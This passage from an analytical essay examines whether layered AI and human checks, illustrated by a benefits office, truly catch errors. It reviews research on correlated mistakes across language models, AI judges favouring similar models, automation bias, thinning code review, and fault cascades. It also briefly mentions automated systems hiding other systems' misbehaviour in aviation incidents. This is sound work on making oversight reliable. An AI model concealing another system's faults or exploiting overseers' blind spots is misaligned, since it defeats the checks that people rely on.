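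Liu and colleagues also consider a hierarchy, in which small groups of agents vote and pass their results up to further groups. If three independent agents are each right slightly more often than chance, a majority vote multiplies their margin over chance by about 1.5. If r is 0.6, the multiplier falls to 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5, or 1.2. Messages between agents also lose information. If each level misreads 10% of the votes it receives, the margin shrinks by a factor of 0.8, which brings the multiplier down to 0.96. Each level then makes the result slightly worse, and a tall enough hierarchy does no better than a coin toss. With independent agents and the same misreading, the multiplier would be 1.2, and the result would improve with each level until it reached a plateau. Liu and colleagues confirmed their predictions only in simulations that share the model's assumptions, so r still has to be measured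 in real systems.

### Wrong answers that language models share

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, HuggingFace and Helm. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong option. Every Helm question has three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most HuggingFace questions have nine, so agreement by chance would be much rarer.

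| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong, by chance | Agreement when both are wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

All the pairs on HuggingFace and 97.5% of those on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance. In one especially odd pair on Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer who chose them because they had different makers would have had almost no protection against shared mistakes.

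The researchers then estimated how much each kind of similarity raised agreement. Having the same developer raised it by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only on HuggingFace, raised it by 7.6 points. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, expected agreement was 5 points higher on HuggingFace and 13.5 on Helm, even when the developers differed. An office that buys the two best models may therefore get a less independent pair than one that buys two mediocre ones. Kim and colleagues report that Goel and colleagues, using a different measure at about the same time, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

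The test questions themselves may explain part of this. A strong model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are on questions with a particularly tempting wrong option, which another strong model is likely to choose too. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, because good models would give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. The models are also old. The newest ones in the paper's hiring experiment included a Claude Sonnet from October 2024 and GPT-4o mini. If the trend has continued, the errors of today's best models are even more alike, but leaderboards from that period can't confirm it.

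A third dataset comes closer to the work of the benefits office. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated a quarter of the combinations by hand. Each model's error was the difference between its rating and the human one. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65. By the formula above, ten such models are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. That figure is probably too low, because fit is a matter of opinion. Whenever the human rater had an unusual view of a résumé, all the models would appear to err in the same direction.

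### AI judges and AI employers

Shared errors also distort the scores when one language model grades another. Kim and colleagues measured this by treating a judge model's own answers as the answer key.

Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 questions. A weaker model is right on 60, of which 55 are among the judge's 80. On the 20 questions the judge gets wrong, the weaker model gets 5 right and gives the same wrong answer as the judge on 9. The judge accepts answers that match its own, so it gives the weaker model 55 + 9, or 64 marks instead of 60. A stronger model that is right on 90 questions gets too few marks, because the judge rejects its correct answers to questions the judge gets wrong. If 78 of its correct answers are among the judge's 80 and it shares 5 of the judge's errors, it gets 83 marks instead of 90.

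Kim and colleagues found that every judge they examined on Helm overrated models less accurate than itself and underrated more accurate ones. Judges often overrated models from their own developer even more. A city that used such a judge to choose a drafting AI would tend to favour a product that shared the judge's faults. If the city then kept the judge to check the drafts, the judge would miss those faults.

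The researchers also simulated firms that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The figure was somewhat higher when all the firms used models from one company or the latest model from each company, and much higher when they all used the same model. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate.

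When Kim and colleagues let firms with one post each make competing offers, the results were mixed. Firms did worst, as theory predicts, when they all used one randomly chosen model, because the best applicants were then less likely to get a job. But firms did best with the latest models, which were more alike than a random selection but also more accurate. Applicants who got a job were more likely to get one they wanted if all the firms used the same model, because an applicant whom that model rates highly receives many offers and can choose between them.

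Applying to more firms helped less in such a market. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to find work as someone who applied to one if firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely if every firm used the same model. Similarly, a tenant who appeals the benefits office's decision gains little if the appeal goes to a system with much the same errors.

### Agreement is not joint error

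The 60% figure is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It does not measure how often both are wrong. If two systems each misjudge 10% of claims and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of claims and give the same wrong answer on 0.6%. If both are instead wrong on 8% of claims, they give the same wrong answer on 4.8%. An office that looks only for disagreements would then miss eight times as many errors, even though the agreement figure is still 60%.

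For yes-or-no decisions, how often two systems agree when both are wrong is not a useful measure, because they always do. If a tenant is entitled to support and both systems get her case wrong, both have refused her. The useful measure is how often both are wrong.

The chance baseline is also disputable, because wrong options are rarely equally plausible. Suppose that three-quarters of all wrong answers to a question fall on one option and the rest divide equally between the other two. Two models that chose independently in these proportions would agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the time, almost exactly the rate Kim and colleagues observed on Helm. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, makes the more general objection that any measure of excess agreement depends on how the analyst defines the agreement expected from independent models, and on which models and questions the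 analyst compares. Jo shows that estimates of monoculture "can virtually disappear" when these choices change.

That is a good reason not to treat the gap between 33% and 60% as a measure of how much AI companies have made their systems alike. But the office still has to deal with every error that both systems make, including those that any two systems would have made because the claim was hard.

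*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 language models to more than 12,000 questions and found 160, or about 1.3%, that all 37 got wrong. If the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options, roughly 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, depending on the question. Every model therefore gave the same wrong answer to some questions, but on others their wrong answers differed, and comparing them would have revealed a problem.

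*Monoculture or Multiplicity* (2025), by Mila Gorecki and Moritz Hardt, tested two opposing concerns: that every system will fail the same person, and that many equally accurate models will treat the same person differently, so that the outcome depends on which model a firm bought. Gorecki and Hardt ran 50 models, from small open ones to the leading commercial ones, on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. They found some support for each concern, but neither dominated. The models were similar, but they rarely all failed the same person, and even a single model's predictions changed somewhat when the prompt was reworded.

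This is compatible with the finding that 20% of applicants would get no interview from any simulated firm, because the two results concern different thresholds. Kim and colleagues had each firm turn away three-quarters of the applicants, so someone could easily miss the cut everywhere. Having more models also helps when a person needs only one favourable decision, because a single dissenting model among 50 is enough. The benefits office has two or three checks, and a lone objection helps a tenant only if the office's rules let it stop the decision.

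The value of changing the prompt is also uncertain. According to Kim and colleagues, an earlier study by Wu and colleagues found that different prompts and settings did not eliminate one model's tendency to write the same kinds of computer code repeatedly. Running the same model with a second prompt is easy, and Gorecki and Hardt's result suggests that it has some value, but it would be rash to count it as a second check.

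### Measuring joint failure directly

A few studies have counted how often two AI components fail on the same case. In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) had two programs sort 82,332 records of network traffic by how serious a threat they posed. The programs were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of the records. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which is 3.53 times the 3.8% expected if their errors had been independent.

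Both programs use classical machine-learning methods, not language models. One is a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees, and the other compares each record with the five most similar ones in its training data. These methods work quite differently, but McDonnell and colleagues gave both programs the same training records and the same 30 measurements of each record. The figure of 3.53 is good evidence that using different methods does not make up for using the same data, but it would be a mistake to quote it as an estimate for AI agents built on language models. Even for classical methods, the result varies with the data. The correlation between the two programs' errors was 0.61 on network traffic but only 0.28 when the researchers repeated the study with hospital records.

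McDonnell and colleagues focused mainly on systems that call in a person when two programs disagree. The benefits office might do this to save caseworkers' time, sending them only the claims on which the two AI systems differ. In the experiment, 57% of the whole system's errors occurred where the two programs agreed, so no one would have been called in to check them. A larger random forest with a slightly different set of measurements was 80.7% accurate instead of 80.3%, but the programs then disagreed on 13.8% of records instead of 15.3%, and the correlation of their errors rose from 0.58 to 0.61. A more accurate program can therefore leave the person with fewer warnings. The changes are small, though they went the same way on the hospital records.

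In the paper, 90.6% of the cases in which the system underestimated a threat occurred when the two programs agreed. This share is high partly because the system used the more pessimistic assessment whenever the programs disagreed, which removed nearly all the underestimates in those cases. Without that rule, about 41% of underestimates would have occurred when the programs agreed, based on a calculation from the published numbers. The rule is easy to apply and makes effective use of disagreement. Most of the remaining underestimates can't be found by comparing the two programs, because their assessments match.

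*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment on language models with 18,000 missions, in which one agent did part of a task and handed it to a second. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and scored the results with a fixed program, so that no AI judge could introduce shared errors. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions on which at least one failed. If the two copies failed equally often, each failed on about 95% of the missions on which the other failed.

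Some of that probably arises because the second agent receives bad work from the first, rather than because they share a blind spot. Comparing the arrangements is more informative. Replacing the second agent with a different model significantly reduced the association between the failures. Choosing a model from a different company did not reduce it significantly further, although Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that it would. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the developer explains only a little. The office should make sure that the drafting AI and the checking AI are not the same model under two labels, but should not pay much extra for a model from a second company.

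### When AI systems vote

If several models tend to choose the same wrong answer, a majority vote will choose it as well. In the test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), the best model answered 90.5% of the questions correctly, while a majority vote among 15 models reached 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

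This can't be explained only by the weaker models in the group. If 15 models were each right only 80% of the time but erred independently, a majority would be right on 99.6% of the questions. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4% of the legal questions, but counting votes can't identify it when most of the others agree on the same wrong answer. The office also couldn't act whenever a single system objected, because 15 systems would raise too many false alarms.

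A much smaller trial had a better outcome. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave three agents the European Chemicals Agency's web pages for nine substances and asked for the official hazard statements. The agents used GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Each agent read every page ten times, and the system kept each statement that at least two agents reported.

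| System | Failures on the seven substances with several hazard statements |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 |

The vote masked 36 of the 37 failures by individual agents. If failures were independent, Gemini and Qwen would be expected to fail together about three times, but they never did. This is only weak evidence of diversity because the failures were clustered, with all of Gemini's on one substance and all of Qwen's on three others. If Gemini's one substance and Qwen's three had been picked at random from the seven tested, there would be a four in seven chance of no overlap.

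Even here, the vote did not beat the best agent, which made no mistakes on these substances. Tunctürk and colleagues advise developers to compare a group with its best member, not with the average, since anyone who decides against redundancy could still buy the best agent. A vote has the advantage that the buyer does not need to know in advance which agent is best. The office may well not know, since it has no official answer for most claims.

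The voter can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues calculated that a voter that was wrong 5% of the time would remove most of the group's advantage over its middle member. The vote's only failure in the trial occurred in this part of the system. A server error caused a call to Gemini to fail, and the software continued with the other two agents. A statement then counted only if both agents reported it, so one that Qwen left out was not counted.

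## Whether people are an independent check on AI

If two AI systems tend to misread the same payslips, the obvious remedy is to have a person read them too. The case for mixed networks assumes that people's mistakes will differ from the machines', and there are good reasons to expect this. A caseworker knows things that nobody has written down, and she can visit a flat to see how many people live there. She is legally answerable for what she signs, and a judge can question her about it. She has something to lose if she signs a wrongful refusal, and the tenant, who is also part of the system, has far more.

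None of this helps if she only reads the same scan and applies the same manual as the AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) makes this point about research, where people and AI systems may rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions. They may therefore agree because they have made the same error.

### Do people and models misjudge the same things?

Forecasting is a good test because people and AI systems can answer the same questions and be scored against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compares three language models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) with the users of Metaculus, a website where people publish probabilities for future events. Spiro asked each model 568 yes-or-no questions and defined its error as the probability it gave minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors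 was 0.77. By the formula for averages in the previous section, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, though Spiro gives 1.3. Some answers had probably leaked into the training data, but the correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78, without the 154 most suspicious questions.

That figure probably exaggerates how far the models share blind spots. Every forecaster's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, so an unpredictable event moves all the errors in the same direction. Suppose each event is a coin toss, and two forecasters independently choose probabilities around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from other research and may not be comparable. Kim and colleagues' comparison of wrong answers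 is better evidence that models share mistakes.

The clearest result in favour of people is that the Metaculus crowd made more accurate forecasts than any of the models. The Brier score is the average squared error of a set of forecasts, so lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scored 0.084 and the best model 0.161. Without the suspicious questions, the scores were 0.100 and 0.212. The crowd had an advantage because it combined at least 20 people who could follow the news while a question was open, whereas each model answered once from a short description. But access to fresh information is part of what people are supposed to contribute. The models are also now old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

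Spiro next looked for signs that the models' biases were reaching human forecasters. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, he compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd had moved towards the models' answers, but it had also moved towards the truth, as forecasts usually do when news comes in. After allowing for that, the crowd moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points of the gap between them, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

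The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small, but a large effect is unlikely because the 95% confidence interval ends at about 0.7 points. The timing is a more serious limitation. The comparison ends soon after ChatGPT appeared and before the three models in the study were released, so forecasters could not have consulted those models. The result is evidence that skilled people with a reputation to protect were independent of AI in early 2023, but it is weak evidence about people who use AI every day.

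In a third study, Spiro sorted questions into five topics and measured how far the crowd and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" in each. Before ChatGPT, their overestimates had a correlation of 0.87 across topics, and both overestimated by 25 points on technology. Afterwards, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what copying would produce. The change is not statistically significant with so few topics, and Spiro treats it as suggestive.

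He concludes that the models learned biases that people already had. If so, the forecasters and models could fail together without AI influencing the forecasters. But the models may instead resemble the crowd because their training data included human forecasts, a risk that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns about. Both would also look biased if surprisingly little happened in the topic they were forecasting. The skin-lesion study described earlier gives slightly more support to people as an independent check, since the dermatologists did not share the models' weakness on the darkest skin.

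### Automation bias

Metaculus users mostly formed their own opinions, but a caseworker usually sees the AI's draft before she decides. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a machine's wrong advice.

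*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges, and had to press a button at each of 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and told them what to do. Skitka told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six others.

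| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | none given |

The aid raised the overall score from 84 to 89 out of 100, but it also raised the students' miss rate on the six events it failed to announce from 3% to 41%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six of its wrong instructions. The higher overall score therefore hid how poorly they caught the aid's failures, which is what a check is for. The students did not think the aid was infallible, since on average they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility missed more events and followed more wrong instructions.

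These were students doing a simple task with an old machine, and a modern AI that gives its reasons may be easier to check, or more persuasive. The effect on a benefits office could still be large. Suppose the drafting AI gets 100 of every 1,000 claims wrong. A caseworker who reads the file and writes down her decision before opening the draft catches 80 of the errors. If she reads a confident, well-written draft first, she catches 30. She then signs 70 wrong decisions instead of 20, although she knows as much as before. If the office had tested her without drafts, its safety calculations would put her miss rate at 20% when it is 70%.

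Adding more caseworkers would be an expensive remedy. Even if caseworkers who saw the draft first missed errors independently, it would take five of them to do better than one who judges the case before seeing the draft, since the chance of all five missing an error would be about 17% (0.7⁵). But their misses would not be independent, because the same draft would mislead them all.

### A second pair of eyes

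Skitka's group also tested whether two people catch more of the machine's errors than one. 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the instruments and did multiplication problems to simulate other duties. On average, pairs and individuals missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number.

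If each person independently missed 31% of the unannounced events, a pair would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. *Automation bias and errors* (2000), the published account of a crew experiment, likewise reports that teams and individuals were equally likely to miss such events. The multiplication problems may have distracted the co-pilots, but real co-pilots and caseworkers have other duties too. Skitka also points to "social loafing", the tendency to make less effort in a group. In a 1989 experiment, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in spotting brief flashes of light as they did alone.

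In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan described how redundancy can make a system less safe. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan warned that extra guards could backfire in three ways. The first is common-mode error, where an added part brings a fault that can defeat the whole system, as when a new guard is willing to help a thief. The second is shirking, where each guard relies on the others to stay alert. The third is overcompensation, where people who feel safer take bigger risks. A benefits office might overcompensate by letting its AI decide larger claims because two caseworkers now sign each one.

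Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. The simulation shows that the reasoning is consistent, but it doesn't measure how often real guards behave this way.

Shirking alone has to be severe before it cancels the benefit of a second person. Suppose a caseworker working alone misses 10% of errors, but two caseworkers each miss 20% because they know the other will also sign. If their misses are independent, the pair misses only 4%, and each would have to miss more than about 32% for the pair to do worse than one caseworker alone. At 20% each, the pair does worse if the second misses more than half of the errors the first missed. That much dependence is quite plausible when both have read the same draft.

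### Teams that do worse than the machine

A person who catches some of the AI's errors can still make the combined result worse. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the combination did 0.46 better than the person alone when the person was the better of the two, and 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes, the studies from 2022–23 alone showed no clear loss or gain, so newer AI might have been expected to make a better partner.

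Later evidence does not support this. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand. They used an AI from a different model family for further checks, but acknowledge that different families may make similar errors.

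The caseworker's figures show how a person can lower average performance. Suppose she corrects 30 of the AI's 100 wrong drafts but wrongly reverses 5% of the 900 correct ones, which is 45. Total errors rise from 100 to 115. She might still make the office safer, if the 30 errors would have made people lose their homes and the 45 are small overpayments. The office could also let her objection send a claim to a colleague instead of reversing the draft, so that her mistakes would mainly take up time. The meta-analyses measure average performance, so they don't show how well a person protects against the worst errors.

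Whether a team can beat its better member also depends on how much its members' errors overlap. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) models this for yes-or-no decisions and gives a threshold for the correlation between human and AI errors. If the AI is much more accurate than the caseworker, and she makes most of her mistakes on cases the AI also gets wrong, she can add little, however the office combines their opinions.

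### More work than people can review

AI also gives people more to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its developers' output with AI. Developers there submit each code change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product. By April 2026 they were submitting 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by a factor of only 1.5.

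| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A review by an AI system | 19% | 84% |

For every 100 changes the company produced at the start, 11 received no human review. By April 2026 it had more active developers and was producing 310 changes in the same time, about 99 of which received no human review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved about twice as many without comment.

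There was no obvious harm to the company. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and after submitting AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add new features. Perhaps the missing reviews had caught little, or the AI reviewers caught the same things. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects and code that will be hard to maintain. They also found that AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author, so reviewers were not simply approving AI code without scrutiny. The company was unusually keen on AI, so its experience may not be typical.

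*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a related pattern in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with such traces, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people caused it. Among people running fleets of AI agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

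The reviews that remain may be less independent too. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers had used AI to understand a change or guide their review of it. This can help a reviewer understand unfamiliar code, but a reviewer who starts from an AI's summary may miss whatever it leaves out. An organization that counts such a review as a human check on AI is partly relying on another AI.

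### Skills after using AI

A person who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the system arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months afterwards. Romańczyk told *Fortune* (Rogelberg, 2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected over-reliance was part of the cause.

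*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that a before-and-after comparison over such short periods cannot rule out changes in the patients or the season. According to The ASCO Post, the examinations that used AI were chosen at random, so the drop cannot be explained by doctors saving the AI for the patients most likely to have growths.

A later Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and counted those in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

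| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when Budzyń and colleagues measured their unaided work. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may be temporary. The AI also had no measurable benefit for the experienced Norwegian doctors, so they may have had little reason to rely on it. A temporary loss would still matter to a benefits office, because caseworkers would have to take over on the day the AI failed, not after months of working without it.

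### When people add protection

A caseworker adds most when she judges the claim before she sees the AI's answer. This takes longer, and staff with a target of 60 files a day could not do it for every claim. Suppose it takes 2.7 times as long as checking a draft, so that she can judge about 22 claims a day instead of checking 60 drafts. If a tenth of the drafts are wrong, checking 60 catches 30% of six errors, while judging 22 claims first catches 80% of 2.2 errors. Both come to about 1.8 errors a day. If judging first takes less time than that, or the office can pick out the riskier claims, she catches more errors by handling fewer files. The remaining claims would go out without a human check, so the office should choose ones where mistakes are easy to correct.

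She also needs separate evidence. She could call the employer, or ask the tenant whether the facts in the draft are correct. The tenant knows her own wages and has no reason to defer to the draft, so she is perhaps the most independent check available. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues report an exploratory finding that people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. But dividing the work can remove a check. If the caseworker establishes the facts and the AI applies the rules, someone else still has to notice when the AI applies the wrong rule.

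Anyone who finds an error must have the authority to stop the decision, and must not be penalized for using it. Making people formally accountable may not be enough. A caseworker who is legally responsible for 60 signatures a day but has no power to slow down mainly gives the office someone to blame. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of planes with airline-type cockpits fly simulated flights with faulty automation, and the accountability the experimenters imposed had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

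Finally, people need practice at deciding claims without AI and at recognising its faults. Regular unaided work would keep caseworkers able to take over, and would show the office how well they judge without a draft. In Skitka's crew experiment, students who learned about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify every instruction worked less well, and showing the word "Verify" beside each one had no measurable effect. None of these measures reduced the number of unannounced events that people missed, so caseworkers who wait for the AI to flag problems are poor protection against those it misses.

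## Whether more links contain a fault or spread it

A caseworker may catch an error too late to contain it. Suppose the drafting AI misreads a change in the law and writes the wrong income limit into a note that AI systems in other offices consult. If she corrects the note within an hour, little harm follows. If she takes a week, those systems may have refused hundreds of people and copied the limit into their own notes, and the correction then has to reach every system the error reached.

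Advocates of overlapping networks say that links make a system adaptable and that faults will be corrected faster than they spread. Whether either claim is true depends on what travels along the links and how fast.

### When a fault dies out

Suppose that in a cascade each faulty part reaches k others and passes the fault on to each with probability q. The first faulty part creates kq more on average, those create (kq)² in the next round, and so on. If kq is below 1, the rounds shrink, and the average outbreak, counting the first part, is

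1 + kq + (kq)² + … = 1/(1 − kq)

With q at 0.2, three links give an average of 2.5 faulty parts and four links give 5. With eight links, kq is 1.6, so each round adds more faulty parts than the last on average. The tenth round alone adds about 110, and in a large network growth continues until few healthy parts are left to reach.

Even with eight links, a fault has about a 30% chance of dying out by luck. This chance, s, satisfies s = (0.8 + 0.2s)⁸, because each link must either fail to pass on the fault or pass it to a part whose own chain dies out. A manager who had seen one or two faults die out could easily think the network safe, although most faults would spread widely.

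More links can also bring more checks. If the checks that come with eight links halve q to 0.1, kq returns to 0.8 and the average outbreak to five parts. Doubling the links does no harm as long as it also halves the chance that each link passes on a fault. Faster repair also limits spread. If an unrepaired part passes its fault to another every five days on average, and staff repair it after T days, then T/5 replaces kq. The fault dies out if repairs take less than five days on average.

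### Waiting for a second confirmation

The office could tell its systems to accept a new income limit only when at least two others report it. A single faulty system then couldn't mislead the others by itself, but the rule does not protect a network in which an error is already common.

Suppose each system has 20 links, and every day it accepts the wrong limit if at least two neighbours pass it on, and drops it otherwise. A faulty neighbour still passes on the error with probability 0.2. If one report were enough, kq would be 4 and the error would spread rapidly. Requiring two reports makes the outcome depend on how many systems are wrong at the start.

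| Share of systems wrong today | Share wrong tomorrow |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 19% |
| 30% | 34% |
| 50% | 61% |

If fewer than about 22% of the systems hold the error at the start, it dies away. Above that share, it spreads until about 90% hold it. If each system had only eight links, the error would die out however many systems held it at first. With more links, a system is more likely to receive the two reports needed for the error to spread.

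The confirmations must also be independent. If a quarter of the systems read the same faulty note, the error starts above the threshold, and every later confirmation traces back to one source. The rule also delays true warnings, since a tenant may be the only person who knows that her payslip is wrong. The office would do better to require several confirmations before it refuses a claim, but let one credible objection pause the refusal.

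### Banks that share their losses

Financial networks face a similar problem. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) proves that dense connections absorb small shocks but spread large ones.

In their model, every bank owes money to other banks and to outsiders such as depositors, and must pay the outsiders first. A bank that suffers a loss may be unable to repay the banks that lent to it, and some of those may then default too. Suppose ten banks owe one another large sums, each has £10 million to spare after paying its depositors, and one of them suffers a loss.

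| Who lends to whom | Banks that default after a £75m loss | Banks that default after a £150m loss |
|---|---|---|
| Every bank lends equally to all the others | 1 | 10 |
| Each bank lends to one other, in a ring | 7 | 10 |
| Two separate groups of five | 5 | 5 |

The bank that loses £75 million covers £10 million itself and fails to repay £65 million. If nine lenders share that, each loses about £7.2 million and survives. In the ring, one lender loses the whole £65 million and passes on £55 million to its own lender. In all, six lenders fail before the loss is small enough for the next one to absorb.

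The £150 million loss exceeds the £100 million that the ten banks have to spare between them, so sharing it brings down every bank. Two separate groups do better because the damage stays in one of them, where the depositors bear the losses that the banks cannot cover. Under the theorem, the fully connected network is the most stable of all when the loss is smaller than the network's total spare money, but as fragile as the ring when the loss is larger.

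Banks have little reason to choose the safest arrangement on their own. In the working-paper version, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2013) show that banks consider how their failure would affect their immediate lenders but ignore the effects on banks beyond them. An office that connects its AI systems to a partner's is in a similar position, since it will probably assess the partner but not the partner's partners.

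The analogy with banks works well for spare capacity. If ten benefits offices lend one another staff, they can clear the backlog from a small AI fault that would overwhelm one office alone. A fault that creates more rework than all ten can handle may leave every office with a backlog, unless each can refuse to send more staff. Banks in the model can't refuse, because they are obliged to pay their debts.

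Spreading harm across many links works badly for false information. Nine lenders can divide a loss of £65 million, but nine offices that receive the wrong income limit each get the whole error. Dense links give no protection against even a small error like this unless some recipients check it against another source. The banking result also depends on defaults, which make losses jump once a bank runs out of money. In earlier work on networks where effects add up smoothly, Acemoglu and colleagues found the ring as stable as any other regular network. An AI developer therefore cannot use the banking theorem to work out how many links are safe.

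### Safeguards that make a system harder to understand

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, made a more general objection in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems where parts interact in unforeseen ways and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. Adding a safety device to such a system adds another part that can fail and gives operators more to understand. It may also tempt managers to run the system harder.

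*When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents. The re-analysis found that links between systems spread faults that would otherwise have stayed isolated. Some automated systems hid the misbehaviour of others, or compensated for it until the aircraft reached an unusual state that was harder to recover from. Devices meant to handle failures missed some and also raised false alarms, and both kinds of mistake misled crews. When the automation was complex enough, parts designed to back each other up could share a dependency that nobody had noticed.

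These flights show that a safeguard can add a connection through which faults can spread, as well as a layer of protection. Because something went wrong on all of them, they can't show how often the same devices prevented trouble.

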